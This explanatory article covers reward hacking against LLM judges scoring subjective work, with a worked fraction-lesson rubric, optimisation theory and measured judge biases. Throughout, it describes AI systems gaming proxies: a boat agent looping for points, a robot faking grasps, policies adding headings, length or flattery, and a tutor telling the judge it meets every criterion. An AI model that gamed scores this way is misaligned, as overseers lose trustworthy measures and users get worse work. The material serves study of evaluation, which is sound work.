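# Reward hacking when a language model judges or optimises a subjective goal

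## Background: scoring a goal that has no answer key

Reward hacking means raising a score without bringing about the improvement that the score was supposed to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number (the reward) for each attempt at a task and gradually shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. For a chess program, the reward can be based on who won. But there is no answer key for a good explanation or a persuasive essay, or for much else that people now ask of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. So developers often give another language model the work and a description of what good work looks like, and it returns a score. A model in that role is an *LLM judge*; some papers call it a verifier or a grader.

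Using a language model as the judge is inexpensive and works on nearly any kind of text. But the judge has access only to the text, while the developer usually cares about something beyond it. The *target* is what the developer wants, and the *proxy* is the measurable score that stands in for it. Both rise when training is working, but in reward hacking the proxy rises while the target stagnates or falls.

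### One explanation, four criteria

Suppose a developer wants a model to explain to a twelve-year-old why dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal (the same fraction upside down). The target is a pupil who understands the reason and can still use it next month. The proxy is a score for "pedagogical quality" from an LLM judge working with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, often weighted. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question.

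The rubric for the fraction lesson is atomic and has four items. Its labels (Essential, Important, Optional) come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on training models with such lists; the weights are made up for the example, and so are the two drafts below. The plain one:

> 4 ÷ 2/3 is the number of pieces of size 2/3 that fit into 4. One whole contains 3 thirds. Each piece is 2 thirds, so one whole holds 3/2 pieces, or one and a half. Four wholes hold 4 × 3/2 = 6 pieces. So dividing by 2/3 is the same as multiplying by 3/2.

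And the decorated one:

> **Great question! You're thinking like a mathematician!**
>
> **Why it works**
>
> Division is the opposite of multiplication. So when we divide by a fraction, we do the opposite: we flip it and multiply!
>
> **Let's try it**
>
> 4 ÷ 2/3 becomes 4 × 3/2 = 6.
>
> **Check your understanding**
>
> Can you say in your own words why we flip? What is 5 ÷ 1/2? You've got this!

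The plain draft gives a reason that still holds when the numbers change. The decorated draft only states the rule, with the word "why" above it. One could build a proof on the fact that division undoes multiplication, but the decorated draft doesn't.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain draft | Decorated draft, lenient judge | Decorated draft, careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the rule holds (Essential) | 5 | yes | yes | no |
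| Works through a concrete example (Important) | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Asks a question that checks understanding (Important) | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Is encouraging and easy to scan (Optional) | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Score | 12 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with an extra term for criteria that describe faults. A response earns the weight of these criteria by avoiding the faults.

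One yes-or-no answer, on the first criterion, decides which draft wins. A judge might get it wrong because it has to follow the reasoning to notice a missing step in an argument. The other three criteria have visible signs: a worked line, a question mark, a heading, a word of praise. The heading "Why it works" also echoes the wording of the first criterion. Headings, praise, length and tone are *surface features*, properties that can change without changing the substance. Chen and colleagues catalogue studies in which cues unrelated to meaning shifted judges' scores.

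Some of the second draft is useful. Asking a pupil for the reason in her own words is good teaching, and a teacher might well repair the middle of the draft and use it. But questions and headings are easy to add to any explanation, whereas finding the explanation is hard, so a process that optimises for points will tend to add the questions and headings first.

### A boat, a gripper and a name

Reward hacking was a concern before language models were used as judges. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a fictional office-cleaning robot that might close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no messes.

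"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several causes of reward hacking that fit an LLM judge rather well. The reward may rest on a partial view of the goal, as when a judge reads an explanation but doesn't observe the pupil it is meant to teach. The reward may also depend on a neural network recognising an abstract concept, such as "pedagogical quality", and people can construct inputs that fool such networks. A third cause is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A cleaning robot's success may ordinarily correlate with how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

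Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

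In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind's safety team, the reward came from people instead of a game. A person picked the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the algorithm built its model of the goal from those choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. To fix this, the team added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This case is closer to the present problem than the boat is, because the robot exploited the limits of what an evaluator could see rather than a badly chosen formula.

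Both cases appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list associated with the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework answers.

People often use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, but specification gaming is the broader term, since an objective need not be a score. A model told to end every explanation with a question that checks understanding may end every one with "Does that make sense?", which games the specification even though no reward is involved. If a judge awards 3 points out of 12 for that question and a training run optimises for the points, the same habit is reward hacking, provided the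 pupil learns no more than before.

### Four ways to raise a score

If a judge scores one draft wrongly, only that score is affected. The error matters much more when a process searches for high scores, because the search can settle on the drafts that the judge scores too high. Developers run such searches in four main ways.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the current policy and gets a score for each. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.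 GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

In symbols, an answer with reward r_i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a group contains four drafts of the fraction lesson, three plain and one decorated. The lenient judge scores the plain drafts 0.67 and the decorated one 1.00, so the decorated draft has an advantage of +1.73 and each plain draft −0.58. The careful judge scores the plain drafts 0.67 and the decorated one 0.58, so the advantages become −1.73 and +0.58. The signs swap but the sizes stay the same, even though the decorated draft led by four points of weight under the lenient judge and trailed by only one under the careful judge. Dividing by the spread removes the size of the gap, so in a group like this a narrow lead affects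 training as strongly as a wide one.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if every answer in a group solves the problem, or none does, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, although the penalty still affects it. Similarly, a single criterion can stop contributing. If the judge credits all the drafts with explaining the rule, that criterion no longer separates them, and the policy learns only from differences in the check-in question and the praise. Group size matters for the same reason. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO often runs with many samples because an answer's value depends entirely on its peers.

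The other three routes do not change the model's weights. The simplest, usually called "best of N", is to draw many answers, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. The user sees only that answer. If fifteen of sixteen drafts are plain and one is decorated, and the lenient judge mistakenly scores the decorated draft highest, that is the one the pupil reads. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of scores both for selecting answers this way and for training.

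In repeated revision, the model writes a draft, the judge scores it and comments on it, and the model uses that feedback to rewrite it. The cycle then repeats. TICK, a method that Chen and colleagues describe, turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to guide the rewriting. This feedback gives the model much more information than a score alone. If the judge comments that the plain draft has no question for the pupil, the obvious fix is to add one line and leave the explanation unchanged.

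Finally, a program can rewrite the instructions instead of the answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of VISTA, a video-generation system in which critic models assess the picture, sound and context, and the system uses their combined feedback to rewrite the prompt for the next round. If a fraction tutor's prompt were rewritten this way, it might gain the instruction "open with praise and close with two questions", and every later explanation would follow that pattern. A person could trace the pattern to its source by reading the prompt, whereas a change to a model's weights is much harder to inspect.

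*Optimisation pressure* is how hard any of these processes searches, and it rises with more training steps, samples or rounds. Some pressure is useful, since a weak search may find nothing worthwhile. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed, so a slightly wrong specification does more harm as algorithms improve. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the target gets worse as the proxy keeps improving. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty for drifting from the reference model as a standard precaution against over-optimisation.

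### What a coding test can settle

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge. Liu and colleagues describe rewards that come from fixed checks, which either run unit tests on the program or compare the model's answer with a known one. The check returns pass or fail without relying on anyone's taste.

Such checks can go wrong too. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an automatic debugging program, GenProg, that "repaired" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, which the evaluation counted as sorted. But anyone who sees that result can agree that it is wrong, and adding a test that the output contains the same items as the input closes the loophole.

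A score for teaching is harder to fix, partly because quality has several dimensions. For open-ended questions in medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues name correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. An answer can improve on one and get worse on another, so someone has to decide how much each counts. If one point of weight in the fraction rubric moves from the explanation to the check-in question, the careful judge gives the plain draft 7 out of 12 and the decorated one 8. This reverses their order, even though the judge has made no mistake.

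Competent people also disagree. Two experienced teachers could differ over whether a tight explanation matters more than a question that gets the pupil talking, without either having misread anything. Chen and colleagues describe a method, LLM-Rubric, that models each rater's own pattern of judgment instead of treating the differences as noise. Disagreement also limits how far anyone can validate a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science and found agreement between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure where 100 would be a perfect match. That is within the range at which human graders agree with one another. But when such a judge and a teacher disagree, no further test can settle who is right, as one could for a sorting routine.

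Chen and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make a score harder to game than a single overall number. The fraction rubric partly supports this, since it names the explanation and gives it the largest weight. But a person or model still has to decide whether a particular paragraph "explains why the rule holds". During training, that is the *training judge*, the judge whose scores the process tries to raise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the policy therefore learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, whatever the rubric's writers intended.

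Judges can differ widely in how they apply the same rubric. Before their main training runs, the researchers gave several candidate judges the same answers to 1,000 medical prompts, with the same rubrics, and compared the verdicts with the majority view of their three leading models. That panel served as the *reference judge*, a separate and usually stronger evaluator that researchers use only for checking and do not treat as ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent of the individual criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, agreed on only 61.9 percent. Nearly all its disagreements were too lenient by the panel's standard, since in 37.1 percent of its verdicts it credited a criterion that the panel had rejected. A developer who trained against that judge would therefore be applying a much laxer standard for medical answers, even with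 the same written rubric.

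## Theory: why optimising a score amplifies the scorer's errors

A lenient judge does no harm in training if it is equally lenient to every answer. If it added two points to every score, the ranking would stay the same, and GRPO would cancel the extra points by subtracting the group's average. Errors do harm when they are larger for some answers than for others.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

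score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is how well the answer serves the target. Bias is the part of the judge's error that depends on the answer, such as extra credit for the heading "Why it works". Noise is the remaining error, which can change when the same judge scores the same answer again. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the average bias of a policy's answers while their average quality stays flat or falls.

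A policy can learn to exploit a scorer's bias because the bias rewards the same feature, such as a heading, every time. Noise is random, so it mostly averages out over thousands of scored answers, though it slows training. Noise matters more when a developer scores each draft once and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose that in best-of-N selection, the quality of a model's drafts is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's error (bias and noise together) is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance v, and is independent of quality.

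The variance of the score is then 1 + v. For normal variables, the best guess at quality from the score is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is independent of quality, that covariance is just the variance of quality, which is 1. So

expected quality, given a score of s = s / (1 + v).

The table applies this to the best of 16 drafts.

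| Error variance | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

A worse judge selects a worse draft but gives it a higher score. A developer who compared judges by how much selection raised the score would therefore choose the worst judge.

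Running the judge several times helps a little. If the error variance of 1 is half bias and half noise, averaging ten runs cuts it to 0.55 and raises the real share from 50 to 65 percent. No number of runs can raise it above 67 percent, because the bias is the same in every run.

Choosing from more drafts widens the gap between score and quality. At an error variance of 4, going from 16 drafts to 1,000 raises the winner's average score from 3.95 to 7.25, but its average quality only from 0.79 to 1.45. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this with the "optimizer's curse", in which people who choose whatever looks best tend to get less than they expected. It concludes that optimising a measure, however weakly, makes missing the target more likely. This calculation doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The developer gets less quality than the score suggested,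 but the winner is still better on average than a draft picked at random, and it keeps getting better as more drafts are added.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the version of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount the score. Here that means dividing it by 1 + v. This corrects the overestimate of quality, but the same draft still ranks first because every score is divided by the same number. Discounting changes the choice only if the developer knows that the judge is less reliable on some drafts, such as very long ones, than on others.

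### Rare errors that are very large

The reassuring part of the last result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes huge errors almost impossible. Imagine a judge that measures quality perfectly, except that it gives 10 extra points for a phrase that is unrelated to quality and appears in one draft in a thousand. In a search over 16 drafts, the winner's average quality is 1.74, almost as high as with a perfect judge. With 100 drafts it is 2.27. With 1,000 drafts it drops to 1.37, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one draft contains the phrase, and such a draft wins almost regardless of its quality.

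The error in that example stops at 10 points. A *heavy-tailed* error has no upper limit, and the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens to average quality when only answers scoring above a threshold are accepted and the threshold keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and very high quality is much rarer than very large error, the average quality of accepted answers approaches what it would be without selection, because nearly every extreme score comes from a very large error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

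El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and in the strong version it is harmful.

The tail also matters for the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the new policy's answers. Developers hope that a small KL divergence keeps the policy from moving far toward answers that the judge scores wrongly.

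Kwa and colleagues show that this hope fails when the tails are heavy. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers scores above 1,000. A new policy gives such answers 0.5 percent of the time and otherwise writes as before. Its average score rises by at least about 5 points, since 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because 99.5 percent of the output is unchanged. If the high scores came from errors, quality has hardly changed. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above 1,000 might be e^−1000, the same gain would require a divergence of about 5 nats. With a heavy tail, repeating the construction at ever higher thresholds can make the average score arbitrarily large while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small.

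This proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are one family among many that score highly, and that capping the reward rules them out. A rubric score between 0 and 1 is capped. GRPO also limits the advantage of a single outlier in a group of n answers to at most √(n − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four.

Optimising a capped score can still go wrong, but more gradually. The lenient judge scores the decorated draft of the fraction lesson 1.00, so a policy has to write that draft about 85 percent of the time to lift the average score from 0.67 to 0.95. If the reference model already decorated a quarter of its answers, the penalty for this change is only about 0.8 nats. The penalty is mild on habits the model already has, and many surface features are such habits.

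Producing strange text requires a policy to diverge much further from the original model. Kwa and colleagues used a search program to find token sequences that scored unusually well with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (a network trained to output a score). A policy that produced the best of these 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by a few hundredths of a point, but would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats. They also plotted Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model and found a roughly normal distribution, though the distribution for random token sequences was harder to classify. The evidence leans towards light tails, but it comes from two fairly small reward models, and a prompted LLM judge may fail differently.

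### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Selection chooses among existing drafts, whereas training and revision change how a model writes them. Both involve allocating limited effort, because there are limits on the length of an answer, the number of revision rounds, and the number of training steps.

In the fraction rubric, a sound explanation is worth 5 points and a check-in question 3. Suppose the explanation takes ten units of effort and the question takes one. The question then earns 3 points per unit and the explanation half a point, so a process that optimises the score adds the question first. It then works on the explanation if it has effort left and hasn't already received those 5 points. The lenient judge awards them for a heading that takes one unit of effort, after which a real explanation adds nothing to the score.

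Effort usually has diminishing returns, which makes the split less extreme. Suppose a writer has 16 units of effort and spends a units on substance and b on surface features. Quality is √a, and the judge adds a bias of k√b, where k measures how strongly it responds to surface features. To maximise the score, the writer shifts effort towards whichever use would raise the score more with the next unit, until both would raise it equally, at a = 16 / (1 + k²).

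| Strength of the bias (k) | Effort on substance | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.79 | 8.94 |

A writer who starts by putting every unit into substance has a quality of 4. At the strongest bias, optimisation lowers that quality to 1.79 while more than doubling the score. Unlike selection with normal errors, this case produces reward hacking in the full sense, because any unit put into surface is taken from substance.

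Economists studied this problem in people long before it came up in language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills and teach only the basic skills on the test. The article also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating.

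In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If effort on the two is fully interchangeable, she will divide her time between them only when an extra hour earns the same on either. An extra hour on thinking skills earns nothing, so an extra hour on basic skills must earn nothing too. The employer who wants both has to pay a fixed wage. In less extreme cases, and for a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of reward for the tested skill is

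reward rate = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills, and d is how much untested effort each extra unit of tested effort displaces. With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and d = 0.6, the rate is 0.4. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the reward should be higher than B₁.

The fixed-wage result assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. A policy in training has no such motive. The nearest equivalent is what the model already does well before optimisation, and a weaker reward preserves more of that. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that one can encourage a task by removing the rewards for competing tasks. In the fraction rubric, a developer could remove the point for being encouraging and easy to scan instead of looking for a better way to score the explanation.

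In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises a proxy containing only some of them. They prove that when limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, the optimisation, if it converges, drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because any resources still tied up in that attribute could have raised the proxy further.

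Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same arithmetic applies to a lesson whose judge sees layout and worked examples but misses soundness and how much the pupil remembers. If the visible attributes start at 2 each and the others at 6.8 each, the total value is 17.6. As optimisation moves resources to the visible pair, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the visible attributes reach 7.1 each and the others are at zero.

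Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the score must be able to fall far enough. There is a limit to how bad a single explanation can be, so the milder result, that value peaks and then declines, is more useful here.

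### Whether any proxy is safe

These examples might suggest looking for a proxy that no search could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that idea precise. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

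In words, switching from π to π′ raises the average score but lowers the average quality. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. This is true of a *trivial* proxy, which gives every policy the same value, and of an *equivalent* proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

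Because language models choose their words partly at random, a safe proxy has to get the spacing between the values of outputs right as well as their order. Suppose a model can write an excellent, a fair or a poor explanation, with true values of 10, 6 and 0. The proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0, which is the right order. A policy that always writes the fair explanation has a quality of 6 and a score of 4. A policy that writes the excellent one half the time and the poor one half the time averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the score from 4 to 5 but lowers the quality from 6 to 5.

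Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are the trivial and the equivalent ones. So no useful simplification is safe against every search in this setting. The result still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, the paper states that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. The original claim fails for two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward is higher for one of them, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or the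 opposite way, which makes it hackable.

These results don't show how often hacking happens. A proxy counts as hackable if any one policy scores higher than another but has lower quality, even if the loss in quality is tiny and no training run would get from one to the other. The definition also counts behaviour with a low score and high quality, which a search for high scores is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and they leave limited optimisation to future work. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues more directly that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that have nothing to do with the goal. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a judge will hold up under unlimited search, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a good judge and a bad one.

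### The variants of Goodhart's law

The examples so far fail for different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Teaching example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is quality plus error, so selecting on it also selects error | The top-scoring lesson of sixteen owes part of its lead to the judge's error |
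| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and quality went together | Two check-in questions help a pupil, but thirty bury the explanation |
| Causal | The feature accompanies quality without producing it | Attentive teachers ask more questions, so a tutor adds questions and pays no more attention to the answers |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | A tutor tells the judge that its lesson meets every criterion |

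The selection table illustrates the regressional variant, and the phrase worth 10 points comes closest to the extremal variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example of the causal variant. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to give credit for length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative. According to the same paper, the adversarial variant was not expected to appear because the models tested weren't capable of it, and the measured trends might break down for models that were.

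It is useful to distinguish these because they need different fixes. Averaging several runs of a judge reduces one source of regressional error, but it doesn't stop a tutor from adding pointless questions.

### Errors that depend on quality

The selection formula assumes that error is independent of quality, which simplifies the mathematics but is probably false for most judges. A judge may easily recognise very good and very bad explanations but score the ones in between erratically. Kwa and colleagues describe a case like this, in which quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

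This judge is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But only middling drafts can have their scores raised by chance, and there are many of them. Fewer than one in ten thousand drafts that score above 5 have a true quality above 5. The rest come from the middle band, so raising the threshold further can't select much excellent work.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, which should prevent over-optimisation if error and quality were independent, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured true reward rising and then falling. Kwa and colleagues think dependence may explain this apparent conflict, since features that produce a large error may also make an answer worse. Wang and colleagues found another sign that bias and quality are entangled in practice, because policies discovered biases faster when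 the features involved tended to appear in successful answers. Theorists have begun to do without the independence assumption, as in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), whose subtitle includes the term "independence-free".

Adding quality and bias together is also a simplification. The lenient judge gives the decorated draft 12 points out of 12, so replacing its empty explanation with a sound one would leave the score at 12, whereas in a pure sum the better explanation would raise it. Features can also interact. The heading "Why it works" may earn credit only when the paragraph below it looks like reasoning. And a heading may help a pupil find her way around a long lesson, so part of the credit for it should count as quality.

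The formula also assumes that a response has a single true quality. Suppose one teacher values a check-in question at 3 points and another at 1. If the judge awards 3, the first teacher sees no bias and the second sees a bias of 2. The formula holds for both teachers, so anyone who claims that a model has hacked its reward needs to say which standard they are using. The claim is stronger when the standards agree, for example if neither teacher thinks that opening with "Great question!" helps students learn fractions.

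### When a useful proxy stops being useful

Developers choose proxies because they track the target, and optimising them does work for a while. The theory supports this. In the effort example with k = 1, suppose the writer starts with only 4 of the 16 units on substance. Optimising the flawed score moves 4 more units there and raises quality from 2 to 2.83. The same score harmed the writer who began with all 16 units on substance. Whether a proxy helps depends on where the model starts as well as on the judge.

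Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state a condition for the early gains. Small improvements in the proxy also improve total value if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and if the optimiser gives up the others only in exchange for gains in the proxy. In the four-attribute lesson, the visible attributes start at 2 and the hidden ones at 6.8. Because the resource limit applies to squares, raising an attribute takes more resources the higher it already is, so a unit of resources initially adds more than three times as much value through layout and examples as through soundness and memory. This advantage shrinks as optimisation proceeds and disappears when all four attributes reach 5. After that, raising the score further reduces total value.

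The corresponding condition for selection is that expected quality must still rise with the score. It always does when the errors are independent and normal. With heavy-tailed errors it eventually stops rising, and with the judge that scores middling work erratically it levels off while still mediocre.

A developer can't find the turning point by watching the score, because the score keeps rising past it. In the four-attribute lesson, the sum of the two visible attributes rises from 4 to 10, where optimisation should stop, and then to 14.1. Finding the turning point requires some measure of the attributes the judge doesn't see.

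## Tests of judges on fixed texts: which surface features raise the score

Researchers can measure a judge's bias without training a model against it. They take a finished text, change one surface feature without changing the substance, and ask the judge to assess both versions. In the fraction lesson, they would add headings to the plain draft, leave every sentence as it is, and check whether it still scores 0.67. They couldn't use the decorated draft for this comparison because it has a worse explanation as well as more headings.

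*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the idea as an equation. If T is an edit that preserves the facts and logic of a text x, an unbiased judge satisfies

average score of T(x) = average score of x,

and any significant difference is bias. One of the paper's edits asks a language model to add a few transitional phrases, which tests for a preference for length. Another inserts a plausible academic citation.

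Changing a text's surface features without also changing its substance is difficult. Headings can make a lesson easier to follow, and a real citation gives a reader some reason to believe a claim. An experimenter therefore has to argue that the feature deserves no credit, and asking some people for their judgement also helps.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues brought LLM judges into wide use with MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions on which GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80 percent of the time. They warned that judges could favour long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own text above text that people considered equally good, and Ye and colleagues built an automated test for a dozen biases. Developers have since replaced most of the judges in those studies, and some of the results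 have changed.

### Formatting, length and position

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the surface feature being tested minus the share for the other answer. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge chose the answer with the feature every time.

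| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred text formatted in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. They chose the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while the fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose it 57 percent of the time on average. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap between them and the four judges is so wide that readability probably doesn't explain all of it.

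For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost tripled the length of each answer without adding facts. Three judges preferred the padded version. The two negative scores may be due to chance, since the margin of error with 50 pairs can be as large as 0.28. All the judges could recognise real completeness, though, and chose the full answer over a truncated copy of it in at least 88 percent of cases.

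The order of two answers can still affect a judge's verdict when the answers differ. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs in which the better answer came first and swapped the order. After the swap, 9.6 percent of the previously correct verdicts became wrong with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, 25.4 percent with Kimi K2 and 45.8 percent with Qwen3-8B. Soumik's scores for position were at most 0.04, and he calls this bias negligible in current models, but his test used two identical answers, and a judge that detects this can declare a tie.

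### Cues attached to the worse answer

A judge's stylistic preference between equally good answers may be too weak to change its verdict when one answer is clearly better. Zhou and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each stylistic cue, a language model added the cue to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, keeping the content as close to the original as possible. The table shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes. The last column is the average over twelve cues, some of which the table leaves out.

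| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Cited authority | All twelve cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 35.2 |

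Length and formatting misled the judges most, while invented citations had fairly little effect on the stronger judges. Flattery and agreement, the features closest to "Great question!" in the fraction lesson, led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reverse 8.1 percent of its correct verdicts and o4-mini to reverse 14.8 percent.

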